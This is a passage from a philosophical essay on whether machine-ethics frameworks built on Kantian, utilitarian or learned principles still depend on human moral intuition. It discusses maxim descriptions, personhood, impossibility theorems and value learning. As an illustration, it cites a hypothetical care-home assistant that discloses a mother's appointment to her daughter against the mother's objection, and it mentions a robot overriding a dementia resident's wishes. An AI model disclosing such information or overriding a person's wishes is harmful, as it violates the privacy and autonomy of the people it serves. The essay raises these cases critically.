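FULL tests whatever maxim it is given, so someone has to describe the action first. Karli's plan to murder Jan, the rival job candidate, fails the test because a universal law of murdering rivals would get Karli killed. But Jan is also a collection of cells, so Karli also plans to destroy a collection of cells to get the job. Other people could act on that maxim by boiling a potato, without endangering Karli. Olson concedes that the murder may pass under this description, and cites the philosophers Barbara Herman and Onora O'Neill for the view that choosing the right description probably takes moral intuition.

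A defender of FULL has a good reply to this example. FULL requires anyone who acts for a purpose to regard the action as a cause of that purpose. Boiling a potato also destroys a collection of cells, but it doesn't get anyone hired. Karli expects to get the job because Jan will no longer be there to take it, and "destroying a collection of cells" leaves that out. A designer could require every maxim to include the features that make the action achieve its purpose, and finding those features is a factual matter. Karli's maxim would then have to mention permanently getting rid of a rival, and it would fail again because the other candidates would get rid of Karli.

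The reply is weaker when the moral problem has nothing to do with why the plan works. Olson mentions Oedipus, who in the Greek tragedy marries a widowed queen without knowing that she is his mother. If he had known, and had married her to become king, the causal requirement would still leave out that she was his mother, because that fact doesn't help him become king. The same difficulty arises with the care home's assistant, which tells the daughter the time of her mother's appointment in order to answer a relative's question. The mother's objection plays no part in answering the question, so it wouldn't be part of the maxim.

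Hooker and Kim can reply that an agent's reasons are psychological facts. Someone with no moral views about sirens could determine whether the ambulance driver would also use the siren to reach the day care centre on time. Hooker and Kim's claim that people supply only facts is plausible in this case.

It is less plausible for Hooker and Kim's concept of interference, which they leave unanalysed and assume is "clear enough for practical purposes". McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, imagines two guests at a party who both plan to eat the last slice of brie. Whoever gets there first stops the other's plan but does nothing wrong. Hooker and Kim could answer that each guest really plans to take the cheese if it is still there, so the plans don't conflict. But by the same reasoning, people plan to go to work tomorrow if they are still alive, so a murderer doesn't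 interfere with the victim's plans either.

The generalization principle might still forbid the murder. But the autonomy principle gives the right answer only if somebody decides which unspoken conditions count. The obvious way to decide relies on the moral judgment that the first guest was entitled to take the cheese and nobody is entitled to take a life.

The words in the principles also need interpreting. In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan describes three ways for a machine to interpret them. Designers can fix one strict meaning for each term, but the machine will then apply it mechanically in cases it doesn't suit. For example, if designers interpreted Kant's rule against using people merely as a means as a strict ban on starting to use physical force against anyone, a robot couldn't pull a resident out of the path of a car. Designers can instead let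 the machine choose among meanings, which gives it loopholes, or have it learn the meanings from human behaviour, in which case it also learns human failings.

Gomez's design has a similar gap. It treats people differently depending on whether they are capable of consent, but Gomez lists the definition of "capable" as an open question.

### Who counts as a person

McDonald's main criticism is that Kim and colleagues make too little of Kant's principle that nobody should treat a person merely as a means. In one invented case, "Lock", a buyer agrees that a self-driving car will stay locked unless the person inside is about to do whatever benefits the greatest number of people. In another, "Veer", everyone owns a self-driving car and has agreed that, when a crash seems inevitable, the car may swerve into a pedestrian, or into several pedestrians if they are fewer than the people in the car.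 Both policies seem wrong, yet McDonald argues that they satisfy all three of Kim and colleagues' principles, because everyone consents, everyone could adopt the policy, and it maximizes benefit.

Kim and colleagues could dispute the consent in McDonald's cases. A buyer who can't find any other kind of car hasn't freely agreed to Lock, and children never agreed to Veer because they don't buy cars. If McDonald fixed these faults, their best reply would be to accept the policies and argue that people can bind themselves to unpleasant terms. McDonald's judgment that the policies are still wrong would then be the kind of intuition that Hooker and Kim reject as an argument.

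McDonald's claim about recognizing persons is harder to answer. Perfect image-recognition software could distinguish humans from everything else without settling who is a person in the moral sense. Different philosophers have defined persons by their ability to govern themselves by moral rules, their desires about their own desires, or their ability to respond to reasons. Peter Singer would count some animals as persons and exclude some humans. The choice of definition changes whom the machine has to protect.

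The best reply is that the principles refer to agents who have reasons and plans, not to "persons", so the test propositions are still matters of fact. Psychologists can investigate whether somebody makes plans. This works well for most adults, but a resident with advanced dementia may no longer make any plans, and then nothing the robot does can violate her autonomy. Her comfort would still count towards total utility, but enough benefit to other people could outweigh it.

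Philosophers in the Kantian tradition usually treat such a result as a reason to revise the theory. *The problem of the Kantian line* quotes John Rawls, who took it as obvious, "and accepted by common sense", that everyone has duties towards people with severe disabilities. Rawls wrote that his theory of justice might have to be rejected if it couldn't be extended to them.

Allen Wood proposes respecting the fragments and necessary conditions of rationality as well as complete rationality. *The problem of the Kantian line* objects that oxygen is also a necessary condition of rationality, and that owing it respect seems counterintuitive. The paper adds that students in informal surveys agreed. It keeps Kant's line where it is and argues that children have value because of their potential, much as an oyster one month from harvest is worth more than one that has just started to form a pearl.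 Both sides use intuitions to decide where the theory has gone wrong.

### Weighing conflicts

Hooker and Kim avoid most weighing by comparing utility only among actions that pass their other tests. A designer who thought that a large enough benefit could override autonomy would reject this ordering. Either approach could apply to everyone alike, so the universality of reason gives no basis for choosing between them.

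FULL has only one principle, so there are no competing principles to weigh. But it doesn't rank the claims of two patients who need the last free bed, and whoever ranks them may well use intuition. RoseOS requires the system to explain its trade-offs but leaves the weighing to a language model that learned from human writing.

Eckersley doubts that designers can find one formula that captures everything people care about. Ethicists have proved several impossibility theorems which appear to show that no formal definition of a good outcome for a population can satisfy all of people's strong intuitions. For example, a formula that adds up well-being ranks 100,000 people with lives barely worth living, at 1 point each (100,000 in total), above 1,000 people with excellent lives, at 90 points each (90,000 in total). Most people find that ranking hard to accept. A formula that averages well-being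 avoids it, but rates an outcome as worse if people with very good lives, at 80 points each, are added to a population that averages 90.

Given these theorems, anyone who trusts every strong intuition must give up at least one, but the theorems don't determine which. A designer who keeps the additive formula has decided, without support from the theorems, that the intuition against the huge population is the weaker one.

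### Deciding what counts as a failure

After proving that murder fails the test, Olson describes the "collection of cells" problem as a limitation. It is a limitation only because murder is wrong. If FULL's own output were the only standard, any maxim that passed would be permissible, and the problem would not count as a limitation.

Hooker and Kim accepted an unexpected result when their principles overturned the ethicists' verdict on the refused pill. Independence from intuition requires this response, but it was easy here because little was at stake. A verdict that almost everyone finds appalling would be a harder test. If designers start looking for a mistake in the axioms whenever they get such a verdict, they are still using intuition to decide which axioms to accept.

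Looking for a mistake doesn't always show dependence on intuition, though. An accountant who calculates that a company has −3 employees checks the arithmetic, because the answer is almost certainly a slip. Likewise, an appalling verdict like FULL's permission for false promises can prompt designers to check whether they left out a relevant fact, such as how trust works. They rely on the intuition as evidence against the theory only if they still reject the verdict after finding no error in the facts or the proof.

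Gomez's standard of failure seems to avoid moral judgment, since the system logs a scar whenever reality differs from its prediction. The tutor's mistake about Python counts as a failure under this standard. But the assistant that told the daughter about her mother's appointment probably predicted correctly that the answer would satisfy her. If so, the standard can be applied without moral intuition, but it doesn't count the disclosure as a failure. Recognizing the disclosure as wrong requires a judgment that the mother had a claim to privacy.

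### Whether intuitions are evidence

Even if first principles depend on intuition, that may not count against them. W. D. Ross thought ethics should start from people's convictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, he called the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people "the data of ethics", as sense-perceptions are the data of a natural science. He thought these convictions carry weight because they represent "the moral reflection of many generations". But in *The Right and the Good* (1930), he allowed that people should give up a conviction when it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection.

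The comparison with perception has a weakness. If a stick looks bent in water, anyone can take it out and measure it, but people can test a moral conviction only against their other convictions, which may share the same error.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls tried to reduce this risk by relying only on considered judgments, which people make when they are calm, informed and have nothing to gain. But two careful thinkers who use reflective equilibrium may still end up with different principles. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann list reflective equilibrium among the methods of working out what people value that are still "underdefined and disputed".

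*The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), by Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, gives a well-known reason for trusting judgments about cases more than principles. Both men had worked with the US commission that set ethical guidelines for research on human subjects between 1974 and 1978. They reported that its 11 members, who had very different backgrounds, usually agreed on what to recommend about particular kinds of research but disagreed much more about why. If this is typical, a machine that starts from principles is relying on what people are least sure of.

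The commission is only one group, and its members may have agreed because they lived in the same society at the same time. They also agreed on three general principles, which they published in the Belmont Report. Their experience is a better guide to research that resembles earlier research than to unprecedented cases, where people may have no settled judgments to agree on.

Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene argue that people should trust some intuitions much less. In the trolley problem, most people would divert the trolley to save five people but wouldn't push someone into its path. In brain scans that Greene and colleagues published in 2001, areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered dilemmas like the push. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer suggested that people evolved a strong aversion to pushing and hitting, but not to pulling levers,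 because for most of human history they could harm each other only at close range. He concluded that the aversion to pushing is no evidence that pushing is worse.

The philosopher Selim Berker replied in 2009 that the brain scans contribute little to this argument. It needs the premise that physical closeness makes no moral difference, which the scans can't show. The premise is plausible, but people accept it because it seems right on reflection. Singer also suggested that the judgment that five deaths are worse than one might be a rational intuition, more trustworthy than an emotional reaction. So even this argument against intuitions exempts some of them. It does support checking where an intuition came from before building it into a machine, particularly when the intuition was formed in circumstances unlike the new case.

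### Arguments from agency

Moral principles would need no intuition if everyone who acts were already committed to them. Gewirth tries to show that they are by arguing that every agent must claim a right to freedom and well-being. Korsgaard attempts the same in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She starts from the fact that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. To answer, they rely on some conception of who they are, such as a parent or a nurse. Korsgaard argues that people need such roles only because they are reflective beings who must have reasons, so anyone who values a role is committed to valuing that reflective nature, or humanity, in themselves. She also argues that reasons are essentially shareable, so they must value humanity in others too.

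Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objects that these arguments don't show why anyone should be an agent. Even if nobody can count as an agent without having certain aims, someone could reply that they don't care about being an agent and are happy to be a "shmagent", who does much the same things without those aims. Similarly, a person who is told that moving a rook diagonally isn't chess might answer that they never wanted to play chess, and would then need a reason to play it. If people need a reason to be agents, the nature of agency can't supply the first reason.

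Some defenders reply that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable, because anyone who asks for a reason is already acting as an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) denies that agency gets its authority from being inescapable. It still argues that philosophers have greatly overestimated Enoch's objection, because both sides misunderstand where that authority comes from. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give existing agents reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent.

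Enoch's objection is less serious for machine ethics than it first appears if Hooker and Kim are right that the agent is the programmer, because a programmer who gives reasons for choosing one design over another can hardly claim to be a shmagent. The weaker step in both Gewirth's and Korsgaard's arguments is the one from the value I place on my own agency to what I owe others. Even if such an argument succeeded, it would supply only the axioms, and somebody would still have to describe the triage patient's situation and weigh the drug against the delay.

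### What any learner has to assume

If designers can't justify the axioms by reason alone, they might hope that a machine could discover people's values by watching what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone isn't enough. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. The person's policy, π, is what they do in every situation, so:

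p(R) = π

A machine can observe π and has to work out both p and R. Suppose a care-home resident always takes the morning pill and always skips the evening one. These explanations all fit:

| What the resident wants | How the resident chooses |
|---|---|
| To stay healthy | Well in the morning, forgetfully at night |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| To do anything except what she does | As badly as possible |
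| Nothing | By a fixed routine |

More observation doesn't help, because the proof holds even when the machine can already predict what the resident would do in every situation. Every reward function can be paired with a planner that would turn it into the same behaviour.

Scientists usually deal with this problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. In any reasonable programming language, the last three explanations are among the simplest, since each needs only a record of the behaviour and a few extra lines. The first has to specify when the resident forgets and how often. They argue, without a full proof, that explanations people would find sensible are always more complex than these. They do prove that reversing both the reward function and the planner gives an explanation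 of about the same length. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore can't tell us whether the resident wants to be healthy and chooses fairly well, or wants to be ill and chooses fairly badly.

A machine that asked the resident would face the same difficulty in principle, because speech is also behaviour. It would have to assume that people usually mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and compare their result with David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. People can interpret each other, and often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions.

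Learning from examples requires assumptions even when values aren't involved. Suppose a machine describes each situation by three yes-or-no features, which gives eight possible situations. If a rule either permits or forbids an action in each situation, there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. After the machine has seen the right answer in seven situations, two rules still fit, one that permits the action in the eighth and one that forbids it. A machine with no preference between rules has learned nothing about the eighth situation. To decide that case, it has to start with some preference, such as one for simpler rules.

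A machine also cannot get rid of its starting assumptions by examining itself. *No Universally Compelling Arguments* points out that programmers could have an AI review its own source code, but the mind doing the review would still be the one they had built, with no separate judge inside it to evaluate the code from a neutral position.

None of these results shows that the starting assumptions have to be moral intuitions. In an experiment Armstrong and Mindermann describe, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. Almost everyone would call this a bias rather than conclude that people with high numbers value chocolate more. That judgment is an assumption about how rational people behave, but it has no moral content. Neither does the preference for simple rules or a pharmacologist's assumption that similar molecules tend to have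 similar effects.

To reach a moral verdict, a system needs at least one premise about what ought to happen, as Kim and colleagues also maintain. That premise doesn't have to rest on the designer's intuition. The triage patient might have said, "Don't take risks to save me a few hours of pain." A legislature might have set a rule for allocating beds, or Korsgaard's argument might succeed. Each of these raises a further question, such as why the patient's wishes or the legislature's rules should count. Many people would answer that ignoring them is simply wrong, but some would argue from consent or fair procedure, and the audit would continue with that argument.

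### Whether dependence is a fault

Relying on intuition is a clear fault when designers deny doing it, because nobody will then check the intuition. Hooker and Kim define autonomy so narrowly that their autonomy principle doesn't protect some care home residents with dementia. A home that believed the system used only logic and facts would have little reason to look for this problem. If the designers wrote that the principle covers only people who make plans, the staff could see at once which residents it left out.

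It also matters whose intuition it is. Nearly everyone thinks that avoidable pain is bad, and a hospital can use that judgment without settling the foundations of ethics. People disagree much more about whether to tell an overseer that a resident has refused a pill, and a few ethicists' opinion is a weak basis for a rule that will apply to thousands of residents. The residents' own views are relevant to that rule, and the hospital can ask for them.

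First principles reduce the number of intuitions a system needs, because a few general ideas replace many verdicts on particular cases. People can also examine these ideas one at a time. But an error in a general idea spreads further. A mistaken verdict about one refused pill might distort one rule about medication, while a mistaken definition of interference affects every decision that involves autonomy, including decisions in situations nobody has thought about. Checking the principles against some firm judgments about cases makes such an error easier to find, but it means the system still relies on intuition.

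Designers who can't avoid making an assumption can still consider the consequences of being wrong when they choose one. In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2018) recommends limiting and carefully choosing the assumptions behind alignment research. Worley would rather researchers ignore an approach that would have worked than pursue one that unexpectedly fails, because a failure could be catastrophic.

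*The problem of the Kantian line* makes a similarly structured argument about persons. Someone gives you a basket of identical white beads and tells you that one is a natural pearl. You can't tell which, so you keep them all safe. A care robot that can't tell whether a resident with dementia still has plans could likewise treat her as if she did, by asking before it acts and stopping if she resists. This loses a little time if she has no plans, but a robot that wrongly assumed she had none could override her wishes every day without recording a violation.
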